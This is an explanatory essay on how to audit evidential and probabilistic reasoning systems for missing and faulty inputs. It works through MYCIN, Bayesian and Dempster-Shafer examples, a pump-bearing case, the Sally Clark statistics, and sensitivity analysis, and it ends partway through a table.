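# Auditing Evidential and Probabilistic Reasoning Systems: How to Find Missing and Faulty Inputs

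## What these systems compute and what an audit looks for

An evidential reasoning system uses explicit rules to combine uncertain evidence into a numerical degree of support for a conclusion. The conclusion might be that a patient has bacterial meningitis, that a company's accounts contain a material error, or that a machine part is about to fail. The system combines several observations because no single observation settles questions like these. An audit checks whether the evidence and assumptions that went into the system are right and whether anything that matters is missing.

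The term "evidential reasoning" comes from work at the research institute SRI International. *Evidential Reasoning* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1982) characterised evidence as information that is uncertain, incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Auditors of these systems face much the same problem with their own evidence. *A Framework for Evidential-Reasoning Systems* (Lowrance, Garvey and Strat, 2008) tied the term to the Dempster-Shafer theory of belief functions. *An Introduction to Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Srivastava, 2010), written for accountants, also applies it to ordinary Bayesian probability. The wider usage suits auditing better because a mistyped reading does the same kind of damage under either calculus.

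### Rules, then networks

Early expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, stored their knowledge as if-then rules. The standard example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One rule might be that if an organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, it is Staphylococcus. Such links are rarely certain, so each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the hypothesis. When two rules with positive factors x and y supported the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy. Gordon and Shortliffe's *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* gives an example in which factors of 0.4 and 0.7 in favour of one bacterium combine to 0.82.

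Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what the factors would have to mean for this kind of formula to agree with probability theory, and found an assumption that appears in none of the rules. The items of evidence must be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. For someone who already knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one finding must give no information about the other. MYCIN's designers assumed this implicitly so that rules could stay modular and an expert could add one without looking at the rest.

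The certainty factors themselves were also less reliable than they looked. MYCIN's designers originally defined a certainty factor by comparing the probability of the hypothesis before and after the evidence. Heckerman takes a hypothesis with probability 0.4, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. Applying the definition to the positive finding first gives a final probability of 0.41, while starting with the negative finding gives 0.76. An auditor who finds "0.7" beside a rule therefore still has to find out what question the expert was answering.

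A Bayesian network replaces separate rules with a single model, a directed graph of variables with a conditional probability table for each. Together the tables define one joint probability distribution. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses a small medical network as its example. Smoking has arrows to lung cancer and bronchitis, a visit to Asia has an arrow to tuberculosis, and further arrows lead from the diseases to shortness of breath and the X-ray result. A doctor enters what she has observed, and the program updates every other variable, including those upstream of the observation. If she learns that the patient has tuberculosis or cancer, both become more probable. If a test then confirms tuberculosis, cancer becomes less probable again because tuberculosis already accounts for the finding, an adjustment that a factor fixed to each rule in isolation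 cannot reproduce.

The drawback of a Bayesian design is its rigidity. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 2013) points out that one cannot add or drop a probability the way one adds or drops a rule, because the design determines which probabilities it needs. This partly helps an auditor, since the arrows show the dependence assumptions. A missing arrow amounts to a claim that two things have no direct connection.

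### A pump bearing

A pump may have a faulty bearing. One in ten pumps of this type has one, so the prior probability is 0.10. Vibration is high, which happens with probability 0.8 if the bearing is faulty and 0.1 if it is not. There is also metal in the oil, which happens with probability 0.6 if the bearing is faulty and 0.15 if it is not. A Bayesian network for this example has three variables, with one arrow from the bearing to the vibration and another from the bearing to the oil.

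The quickest route to the answer is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.10 becomes 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. That gives 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the vibration and 0.6/0.15 = 4 for the oil. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × 8 × 4 = 1/9 × 32 = 32/9

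Odds of 32 to 9 equal a probability of 32/41, or about 0.78. Multiplying by 4 is valid only if the oil and vibration findings are independent given the state of the bearing, the same kind of independence that MYCIN assumes.

Heckerman's reconstruction does the same calculation in logarithms, so updates add instead of multiplying. It also separates two quantities that are often confused, the strength of the evidence and the resulting probability. On one natural version of his scale from −1 to 1, the two pump findings together have a certainty factor of 0.94, which measures how strongly they support the bearing hypothesis. Because that hypothesis had a low prior, the findings raise its probability only to 0.78.

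Engineers do combine these two kinds of evidence. In *Transmission Bearing Damage Detection Using Decision Fusion Analysis*, Dempsey, Lewicki and Decker (2004) studied a helicopter transmission in which two bearings failed unexpectedly on a NASA test stand. The debris sensor sat downstream of both gears and bearings, so it could not indicate which component was shedding metal. Gears can also dominate the vibration signal. In the second failure, the accumulated debris never reached the alarm limit of 197 milligrams, but it did pass a warning limit set at a tenth of that. The bearing's outer race turned out to be damaged. Whether a system would record "metal: yes" for that bearing depends on which limit someone chose.

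### What 0.78 can conceal

An input is anything the system takes as given. In the pump calculation, the inputs are the two readings, the prior, the four conditional probabilities, the assumption of independence and the list of possibilities (here just faulty or not). A faulty input is one that is wrong, and a missing input is evidence, a dependence or a possibility that bears on the conclusion but was left out. Suppose that one thing is wrong with the pump calculation and the engineer reading the result does not know it.

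| What is really the case | Correct odds | Probability displayed | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is amiss | 1/9 × 8 × 4 = 32/9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The oil finding merely repeats the vibration report | 1/9 × 8 = 8/9 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| The vibration reading was really low | 1/9 × 2/9 × 4 = 8/81 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| A maintenance record with likelihood ratio 0.1 is missing | 1/9 × 8 × 4 × 0.1 = 3.2/9 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

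The repeated report could arise innocently if a technician sees the vibration alarm, assumes the bearing is shedding metal, and ticks the oil box without drawing a sample. The tick then adds nothing to the vibration report, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but the system uses 4. Real overlaps are often partial, in which case the oil finding's likelihood ratio is between 1 and 4 and the correct probability is between 0.47 and 0.78. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, note that a rule-based system with certainty factors similarly counts the same evidence twice when two redundant rules both succeed. An auditor can class the fault as a faulty input (a false independence assumption) or a missing one (an absent dependence), and the choice makes little difference.

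The wrong vibration reading is an ordinary mistake, and it is the most harmful of the three. A low reading has probability 0.2 if the bearing is faulty and 0.9 if it is not, so the ratio should have been 2/9. The system used 8, which is 36 times too large.

The maintenance record might state that a fitter replaced the bearing last week. A ratio of 0.1 means that such a record is ten times as probable for a sound bearing as for a faulty one. Every number the engineer can see is correct, but the answer is three times too high because the calculation leaves out the record.

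An engineer who opens the pump whenever a fault is more likely than not would open it based on the displayed figure, but not on any of the three corrected figures.

### Modelling the evidence instead of the answer

A belief function distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities, so some of the mass can be assigned to a set without being divided among the possibilities in it. Shafer, who developed the theory from earlier work by Arthur Dempster, gives the example of Fred, who speaks truthfully 80 per cent of the time and carelessly the rest. Fred announces that the streets are slippery. This is true if he is speaking truthfully, but if he is speaking carelessly, his announcement is no evidence either way. The announcement therefore supports "slippery" to degree 0.8 and "not slippery" to degree 0.

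A Bayesian who wants to use Fred's 80 per cent also needs a prior probability that the streets are slippery and the chance that Fred's careless remarks happen to be true. Shafer says that a Bayesian argument uses a probability model for the answer to a question, while a belief-function argument uses a probability model for the evidence bearing on it. He grants that the Bayesian argument is more convincing when there is good evidence for the extra numbers, because it takes more into account.

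Suppose the pump's vibration evidence assigns mass 0.7 to "faulty" and 0.3 to the whole set, "faulty or not". The oil evidence assigns 0.5 to "faulty" and 0.5 to the whole set. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets.

| | Oil: faulty (0.5) | Oil: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Vibration: faulty (0.7)** | faulty, 0.35 | faulty, 0.35 |
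| **Vibration: uncommitted (0.3)** | faulty, 0.15 | uncommitted, 0.15 |

Belief in a fault is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.85, or more briefly 1 − 0.3 × 0.5. For two sources that agree, this is exactly MYCIN's x + y − xy, as Gordon and Shortliffe showed. (When sources contradict each other, some of the products fall on the empty set and the rule has to rescale the rest.)

The remaining 0.15 is the ignorance mass, which is not evidence that the bearing is sound. In Srivastava's example, an auditor reads a company's security policies and finds weak support, 0.3, for the claim that its information system is secure. A belief function leaves the other 0.7 uncommitted, but a probability of 0.3 assigns it to "not secure", even though the auditor has found nothing wrong. A belief of zero means only that evidence is lacking, while a probability of zero means the claim is impossible. For the pump, the Bayesian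 0.78 comes with a probability of 0.22 that the bearing is sound, whereas the belief of 0.85 comes with a belief of 0 that it is sound.

An auditor cannot rely on ignorance mass to reveal missing evidence. *Using the Dempster Shafer Scheme in a Diagnostic Expert System Shell* (Biswas and Anand, 2013) describes a program in which the expert rates the relevance of a piece of evidence from 1 to 10 in the rule editor, and a rating of 8 leaves 0.2 uncommitted. A rule's ignorance mass is therefore an input, and the expert can get it wrong. In the pump example, leaving out the maintenance record does not change the ignorance mass of 0.15. The repeated report is worse, because counting its one source twice cuts the uncommitted mass from the correct 0.30 to 0.15 and makes the system look better informed than it is.

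The belief-function version also does not use the rate of faulty bearings, which is one in ten. If that rate is a guess, an argument like Shafer's can be made for leaving it out, but if the workshop has good records, the rate is a missing input.

Independence matters here as much as it did in MYCIN. In Shafer's example, the listener also has a thermometer that is 99 per cent likely to be working and whose reading rules out ice. If Fred's carelessness is independent of whether the thermometer works, belief in slippery streets is 0.04. If Fred is 90 per cent likely to talk carelessly when the thermometer is broken, it is 0.005. Each source has the same belief function in both analyses, so a checker who examines the sources one at a time can't tell the analyses apart.

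### Auditing, explaining and testing

Auditability is how well a checker with a given amount of time and skill can detect and locate missing and faulty inputs from what the system displays. It depends on the checker as well as the system. For example, a pump engineer with only a minute to check may miss a repeated report that they might catch in an hour.

In AI governance, auditability has a broader sense. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. The paper distinguishes it from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system reaches decisions. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised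 parties to be able to reconstruct and verify decisions and actions afterwards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to the pump example. Its conditions include obtainable records and a decision rule set before the check begins. It also treats the completeness of the records as separate from their integrity, so a log that is free of tampering can still lack a relevant entry.

Explaining a result is a different job from auditing it, though the two share tools. Xu (2013), in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*, gives two reasons to build explanations into a system: they raise users' confidence, and they help engineers refine its knowledge. Raising confidence can work against an audit, because users should not be confident in the last three rows of the pump table.

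Derks and de Waal distinguish explanations of a network's model, reasoning, evidence and decisions. They leave explanation of the model out of their taxonomy because it concerns how the network is built, but it is the kind an auditor most needs. According to *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014), it is the kind that lets experts examine the stored knowledge and even update it.

The medical network illustrates the gap. Suppose the patient is short of breath. One of the methods that Derks and de Waal demonstrate scores every candidate explanation, and bronchitis gets 6.1 against 2.0 for the runner-up. That result follows correctly from the network, but it would be the same if the patient actually had asthma, for which the network has no variable. Similarly, "probably faulty, mainly because vibration is high" is a faithful explanation of 0.78 even if the vibration was actually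 low.

Testing a system's accuracy on known cases is different from auditing its inputs. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers. Eight outside specialists, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. In one case an important clue was purpura, a purplish rash. Yu and colleagues remark that even if the examining doctor had overlooked the rash, MYCIN would have treated for the right disease because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. They count this as a virtue, and it does help the patient, but it also means that a correct answer is weak evidence of complete inputs.

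Tests also mostly check the general part of a system. Suppose a workshop opened a thousand pumps with high vibration and metal in the oil, and found 780 bad bearings. That result would strongly support the probabilities in the tables, but it wouldn't help detect a mistyped reading for a particular pump. Even for the general part, the support is limited. Suwa and colleagues observe that hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors, so they wrote a program to check the rules directly.

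### The same case as a graph

An argument graph is a diagram of claims, evidence, inference steps and objections that shows which support or attack which. People can draw one by hand, in any of several notations, or extract one from a Bayesian network by methods that *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) lists among the ways to explain such networks. The pump needs three nodes:

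```
            The pump bearing is faulty
               ▲                  ▲
      supports │                  │ supports
               │                  │
      Vibration is high    Metal in the oil
```

The graph leaves out some of what the calculation contains: the ratios of 8 and 4, and the prior. It gives each item of evidence its own node, which helps with some of the hidden faults more than others. A checker who asks where each lower node came from may discover that the oil entry is based on the vibration alarm, and would then redraw it beneath the vibration node. The wrong reading does not change the graph unless the node includes both the measurement and its source.

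The drawing doesn't show that the maintenance record is missing either. But someone who knows pumps might notice that both arrows are marked "supports", which the figure 0.78 doesn't show, and ask what could count against the claim.

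## Listing every input and tracing where it came from

An auditor starts by listing every input in a register. For each input, the auditor records who supplied it, when, for which claim, and on what basis.

| Class of input | In the pump example | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Vibration high; metal in the oil | The raw measurement, the instrument or person, the time, and the limit that separates "high" from "normal" |
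| Prior | 0.10 | Which pumps someone counted, over what period |
| Conditional probability | 0.8 and 0.1; 0.6 and 0.15 | The test data, or the expert's name and the question the expert answered |
| Source reliability | None entered, so the system takes both reports at face value | How often this source has been right about this kind of thing |
| Weight | Masses of 0.7 and 0.5 in the belief-function version | Who set it, on what scale |
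| Independence assumption | Oil and vibration independent, given the bearing | The reason for believing it |
| List of states | Faulty, not faulty | Who drew it up, and what they left out on purpose |

Somebody entered the readings and the probabilities, so those rows usually have an owner, but the last two rows often don't. An independence assumption may exist only as a missing arrow in the network, so the auditor has to infer it from the structure and add the row herself. Ten findings make 45 pairs to consider, and checking pairs is not always enough, because three findings can be independent two at a time and still be dependent when taken together. In a large system, it makes sense to rank the inputs by influence before tracing every row.

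Noting which claim an input was for can change the answer. Suppose the workshop got its one in ten by counting only pumps that operators had sent in because of high vibration. The prior already includes the vibration evidence, so multiplying by 8 counts it twice. The correct odds are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.78.

### Two entries with one origin

To find double counting, the auditor traces each entry back to an event outside the system, such as an instrument taking a reading, and checks whether any entries share an origin. The pump's vibration entry leads to a log file and then to a sensor on the housing. The oil entry leads to a ticked box on a form and then to a technician. The form has no sample number, so the auditor asks the technician what he looked at, and he says that the vibration alarm was on. Both entries come from the same sensor, so the oil entry is a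 repeated report and the correct probability is 0.47, as in the earlier table.

Real answers are often vaguer. The technician may say that he usually draws a sample but sometimes just ticks the box when the alarm is on. If he skips one sample in ten, regardless of the bearing's condition, the probability of a tick is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 for a faulty bearing and 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.235 for a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, and the probability of a fault is 0.71. If he skips half the samples, the ratio is 1.4 and the probability 0.55. Even a few skipped samples weaken the evidence considerably because real samples from sound bearings rarely contain metal, so false ticks make up a large share of the ticks for sound bearings.

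Inputs traced to different sources can still have a common origin. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns medical papers into recommendations. When it merges duplicate claims, it keeps the source records of all the supporting papers, including title, journal, year and study design. Those details identify the papers but not the patients, so two papers about the same trial could still be mistaken for independent sources.

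An auditor can also merge inputs that should stay separate. Oil samples from different days may both read "metal: yes" but still be separate pieces of evidence. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026), which sets rules for mapping the steps of a proof, requires recorded evidence before two steps can share an entry, and a similar-looking formula is not enough.

### The Sally Clark case

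In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Clark, R v* (2003) explains why her convictions were unsafe and describes both a faulty input and a missing one.

The faulty input was a probability. Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, testified for the prosecution about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which a baby dies suddenly and doctors can find no cause. A large government-funded study put the chance of one such death at 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, with none of three known risk factors. Meadow squared this figure to get a chance of about 1 in 73 million for two deaths.

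Squaring is valid only if a first cot death leaves the chance of a second unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody had justified this assumption with data, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. If the chance of a second death were 1 in 100, for example, the combined figure would be 1 in 854,300, about 85 times as likely as the jury heard.

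The study's text, which the jury did not receive with the table, contained most of the information needed for the register row. According to the text, the table was meant to help direct health care to families at higher risk, not to diagnose individual deaths. It also included a warning that the figures took no account of other factors that might run in families.

Even a correct figure would have given the jury only half of the comparison they needed, because it covered only one explanation for the deaths. Two murders in one family are also very rare, and the Royal Statistical Society pointed out that what matters is how likely the deaths are under each explanation.

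Professor Berry, an editor of the study and a defence witness, told the jury that simply squaring the figure was illegitimate, and the judge warned them about relying on statistics. At the first appeal, in 2000, the judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but they upheld the convictions because they considered the rest of the case overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) complained that the judges had accepted written submissions on the statistics instead of examining the expert evidence.

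The rest of the case was missing an input, the microbiology results from Harry's post-mortem. The pathologist, Alan Williams, sent samples for testing that day, and the laboratory found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* at several sites, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. A consultant microbiologist wrote to Williams that it probably had not contributed to the death, but that such a widespread contaminant was somewhat unusual. Williams considered the results, discounted them, and did not mention them in his three statements or at the trial. The prosecution's lawyers knew no more about them than the defence did.

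The jury nearly found the gap when they asked, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" The prosecution recalled Williams to answer. The judges at the second appeal found his replies factually accurate, but he did not mention the abnormal results. Dr Keeling, a prosecution expert, later said she had assumed there were no significant results because she had not seen any. In the file that doctors on both sides used, a test with a worrying result looked the same as one with nothing to report.

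At the second appeal, one specialist testified that infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death, and another testified that the known facts did not fit this. The Court of Appeal found them equally impressive. It quashed the convictions because a jury that had heard this evidence might have decided differently. The judges added that the statistics would in all probability have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the parties had argued them fully. With the evidence of infection missing, the case had looked complete to the first appeal court, which excused the bad statistic for that reason.

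The medical evidence also had a shared origin. Three other prosecution experts said that a small tear inside Christopher's lip was unlikely to have come from attempts to revive him, but all three relied on Williams's report that the tear existed, because the photographs were too poor for anyone else to judge. Williams had first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection and changed his mind only after examining Harry, so an error about Harry could affect the verdict on Christopher.

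The judges said that a pathologist's report should list everything he was told beforehand and every investigation made, including those that found nothing. If he dismisses an abnormal finding, he should record it and explain why. Williams said that his practice was to leave out additional results he considered irrelevant to the cause of death, which the court paraphrased as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". The judges' requirements would also serve as a rule for most registers.

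### Tracing a conclusion back to a rule

An expert system can do part of this tracing automatically. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, describes how a doctor could type WHY in response to one of the program's questions to see the rule that prompted it. Typing WHY again moved up the chain of reasoning towards the main goal, and typing HOW moved down its branches.

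Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, built on this with TEIRESIAS, a program that helps an expert find out why MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion. In his demonstration, MYCIN lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of an infection, and the expert objects. The search then goes as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, Rule 184. It applies when the organism's general category is unknown and three laboratory findings hold.
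2. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out the category, Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have established that category and marks the condition that failed in each.
4. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here. A rule must therefore be missing.
5. The expert supplies one, and TEIRESIAS runs the case again. The wrong bacterium disappears, and two that MYCIN had missed now appear.

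TEIRESIAS stores each new rule with its author, its date, the case that prompted it and the author's reason for adding it. Davis required this because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense.

The trace gets from a wrong answer to a missing rule in a handful of questions, which is impressive, but Davis had planted the fault by deleting an existing rule, and he is named in the session as the expert who finds it. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work for a doctor who doesn't already know the answer. The method also needs someone to notice that the conclusion is wrong, and an engineer looking at 0.78 for a pump bearing can't tell that from the number alone.

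The new rule has a strength of 0.8, and the reason on file is that MYCIN had failed to work out the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion. That explains why Davis wanted a rule, but it gives no medical grounds for the rule or for the 0.8. Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that this is a general problem with MYCIN because the disease models that justify its rules lie outside the program. A trace therefore stops at the rule, and the auditor has to ask a person or look up a study to find those grounds.

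### The provenance designs of 2026

A record of how something came to exist is called its provenance. Several designs from 2026 extend this kind of record to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools. *LEDGER* (2026), for example, links the claims in an agent's final answer to the files and command outputs behind them, and links those files and outputs to the raw log of the session.

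A reviewer who sees only part of the log can miss how inputs are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, compares the full record of an agent's run with a simpler view limited to evidence. In its worked example, the evidence view keeps seven of the full record's twenty links. Among other things, it omits which claim triggered a particular tool call. The pump's double counting depends on a similar link, because the alarm prompted the technician's tick. A diagram limited to evidence could show the tick and the alarm as two separate supports.

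Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, joins an argument graph to provenance records. The records follow PROV, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. For the pump, the tick would be an entity, the inspection an activity and the technician an agent. In Moghaddam's design a language model drafts the graph, and a fixed program accepts or rejects the draft. Its main rules are:

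- Every claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
- The evidence comes from an authorised type of source.
- All the steps that the policy requires are present.
- Conflicts between claims appear in the graph as objections.
- Every node that the model wrote has a record of the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any human edits.

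These rules stop a claim with no evidence link from being included unmarked, but they are weaker against bad evidence. The technician's tick would pass if inspection forms were an authorised source, and Moghaddam notes that linking a claim to a source guarantees neither correctness nor completeness.

In *Beyond Natural Language*, He and Liu (2026) present LARA, a language for writing out the argument for a research claim so that a program can check it. The writer tags each premise as observed, attested, assumed or certified and gives its source. The checker reports exactly which of these premises a conclusion uses, a property that He and Liu prove. An auditor who doubts one measurement can therefore look up every conclusion that depends on it. The checker marks a claim that has no complete argument as "gap", which is a separate status from "defeated".

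Suppose an auditor removes the pump's maintenance record from the register because nobody can confirm it. The record was evidence against a fault, so removing it makes the fault look more certain. LARA also guards against this: when it sets aside doubtful evidence, it labels the claims that might be affected "evidence-blocked" instead of reporting them as justified.

He and Liu tried the language on 60 claims from research records, and 48 came out as gaps. The original research may still have supported those claims, since a machine had translated the records and human review was still pending. The arguments that succeeded rested on 38 premises, and only 15 of these pointed directly to an equation, table, figure or theorem in a paper.

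Neither design has been tested for whether it helps people find faults. Moghaddam's evaluation consists of properties that follow from the rules, plus worked examples. To evaluate their checker, He and Liu switched off parts of it and counted the defective programs that got through. Without the check for unanswered questions, for instance, it accepted 18 programs with incomplete support. This is good evidence that the check catches the defects it was built for, but no human auditor took part. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) defines audit effort as the time people need to verify a claim, and proposes counting the steps and sources behind each claim as an automatic substitute. I expect that count to mislead on the pump, where the oil finding has a very short trail but most of the effort is in asking the technician what he did.

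A complete record of origin does not make an input true. *TRACE* (2026), a format for recording an agent's reasoning with its provenance and revision history, comes with the disclaimer that it is "not a truth oracle". The register might correctly give the sensor, the time and the technician for the pump's vibration reading, and the reading could still be wrong. If the technician mistyped the value, the auditor can find the mistake by checking the sensor's log. But if the sensor is broken, the records will all agree on the wrong value.

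A register built from the system's contents also cannot include what nobody entered. The pump's missing maintenance record, for example, has no row to trace. Davis, writing about MYCIN, similarly saw no easy way to deduce from a knowledge base's contents alone that it is incomplete. Completeness checks can find some gaps in the rules, but they won't find an unreported test result. A second list that someone else keeps can help, such as the maintenance office's job sheet or a laboratory's log of samples received. Harry Clark's samples had gone to the hospital's laboratory and then to two others, in Manchester and London. Comparing any of their logs with the pathologist's report would have shown that results were missing.

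## Finding which inputs drive the conclusion

Few auditors have time to trace every row of a large register. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (Van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013) studies a Bayesian network with 932 probabilities for judging how far a cancer of the oesophagus has advanced. An auditor facing that many inputs can rank them by how much each affects the conclusion and check the most influential first.

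### Weights of evidence

The contributions to the pump's result are easier to compare as logarithms, which add instead of multiplying. A finding's weight of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit in favour of a hypothesis doubles its odds.

| Input | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/9 | −3.17 |
| Vibration high | 8 | +3.00 |
| Metal in the oil | 4 | +2.00 |
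| Total | 32/9 | +1.83 |

A total of zero bits would mean even odds, and 1.83 bits in favour corresponds to the earlier probability of 0.78. The prior is the largest entry, so an auditor with time for only one check might examine the records behind the one-in-ten figure.

The weights can be added only if the findings are independent given the state of the bearing, as Xu also notes. Otherwise, the auditor has to work out the oil finding's weight given that vibration is already high. That weight is 0 instead of 2 if the oil finding only repeats the vibration finding.

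Leaving out one finding at a time ranks the pump findings in the same order. The probability of a fault falls from 0.78 to 0.31 without the vibration reading, and to 0.47 without the oil finding. On the probability scale, the contributions no longer sum to the total change, because the two falls together exceed the 0.68 by which the findings raised the probability from its prior of 0.10.

A wrong reading can distort the total more than a missing one. A low vibration reading would have had a weight of −2.17 bits, so typing "high" for "low" shifts the total by 5.17 bits. The same mistake in the oil reading shifts it by 3.09 bits. An auditor who mainly suspects typing errors should rank the readings by these larger shifts.

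### Discounting one source slightly

The belief-function version of the pump has no likelihood ratios, so it needs a different test. *Explaining Evidential Analyses* (Strat and Lowrance, 1989) bases its test on discounting, which means treating a source as slightly less credible. The analyst multiplies every mass that the source commits by a credibility α and moves the remainder to the whole set, so the source keeps its full force at α = 1 and has none at α = 0. To test one source, the analyst lowers its α a little below 1, recalculates the conclusion, and divides the change by the size of the discount, which approximates a derivative.

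For the pump, discounting the vibration evidence reduces its committed mass from 0.7 to 0.7α. Belief in a fault becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.7α) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.35α

The derivative is 0.35, so a discount of 0.01 lowers belief by 0.0035. Discounting the oil evidence instead gives 0.7 + 0.15α, with a derivative of 0.15.

These derivatives are easy to compute because the pump's two sources agree. When sources contradict each other, Dempster's rule rescales the masses, and Strat had to approximate the derivatives numerically. Xu and Philippe Smets proved that the approximation is unnecessary if the analyst skips the rescaling. The sensitivity then equals belief with the source minus belief without it. For the pump, that gives 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 for vibration and 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 for oil, the same as before. This works because each product in Dempster's rule contains exactly one mass from each source,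 so without rescaling, belief is a linear function of α, and its slope equals its value at α = 1 minus its value at α = 0.

With rescaling, the line becomes a curve that can be very steep near α = 1. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) gives a case in which two highly reliable analysts contradict each other. Discounting one by 1 per cent and the other by 2 per cent changes the combined belief enormously, and small differences between the two rates also matter. An auditor then has to treat the discount rates as influential inputs.

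In Xu's example, a captain wants to know how many days late a ship will arrive. Loading problems, a forecast of foul weather and maintenance can each delay departure by a day, and more delays can follow at sea. The captain has some evidence about each of these three causes. The table shows how each item of evidence changes belief and plausibility for the hypothesis that the ship will be at most one day late. In this unscaled version, the plausibility of a hypothesis is the total mass that does not contradict it, excluding any mass on the empty set. The last column shows a separate measure of how much information each item adds about the delay as a whole.

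| Evidence about | Change in belief | Change in plausibility | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | +0.266 | −0.155 | 67.60 |
| Loading | +0.181 | −0.058 | 60.47 |
| Maintenance | +0.084 | 0 | 102.95 |

Xu interprets the two signs together. If belief and plausibility both rise, the evidence supports the hypothesis, and if both fall, it counts against it. If belief rises and plausibility falls, the evidence reduces ignorance without necessarily favouring either side. If belief falls and plausibility rises, the evidence adds to the confusion. On this reading, only the maintenance evidence supports a prompt arrival. It also lowers the plausibility of a delay of four days or more by 0.129, without raising belief in such a delay. The forecast and loading evidence only reduce ignorance.

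The two rankings put different inputs first. The forecast has the largest effect on belief in a prompt arrival, while maintenance has the smallest effect on that belief but provides the most information. An auditor who cares about one hypothesis should use the changes in belief and plausibility. The information measure suits a general check. It also usefully ranks an expert's evidence higher when he overstates his certainty, because the measure increases as a source leaves less mass uncommitted and becomes infinite when none is left.

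*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes a working program, Horizon, that uses this measure. Horizon highlights the links from the most influential evidence to the conclusion. In the example shown, that evidence is an eyewitness report. A user who doubts the report can discount or remove it and then recalculate.

### Changing one probability at a time

Removing a finding from a Bayesian network tests that finding but not the probabilities in the network's tables. To test those, an analyst can vary one table entry and see how the conclusion changes. The brute-force method reruns the network for many values of every entry. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) sets out to improve on this method.

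A short derivation makes most of those runs unnecessary. Pick one value for every variable in the network. The probability of that combination is a product of one entry from each table, so x appears in it at most once. When x changes, the other entries in its row must change as well to keep the row's sum at 1, and analysts usually scale them in proportion, which keeps everything linear in x. Adding up all the combinations that fit the evidence therefore gives an expression of the form cx + d. Adding up only those in which the hypothesis is also true gives ax + b. The answer is the second sum divided by the first:

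f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

This is the sensitivity function. Its constants depend on the rest of the network, and a few runs are enough to find them.

Let x be the probability of high vibration in a sound bearing, which the pump calculation takes to be 0.10. A faulty bearing with both findings has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. A sound bearing with both findings has probability 0.9 × x × 0.15 = 0.135x. The probability of a fault is then:

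f(x) = 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.135x)

At x = 0.10 this is 0.78. It falls to 0.5 at x = 0.356, where 0.135x equals 0.048. The engineer would have reason to leave the pump closed only if sound bearings vibrated more than three times as often as the workshop believes.

The same calculation works for the other four probabilities. Each slope in the table is the rate at which the answer changes as that probability moves from its present value.

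| Probability of | Value used | Slope | Value at which the answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty bearing (the prior) | 0.10 | +1.90 | 0.030 |
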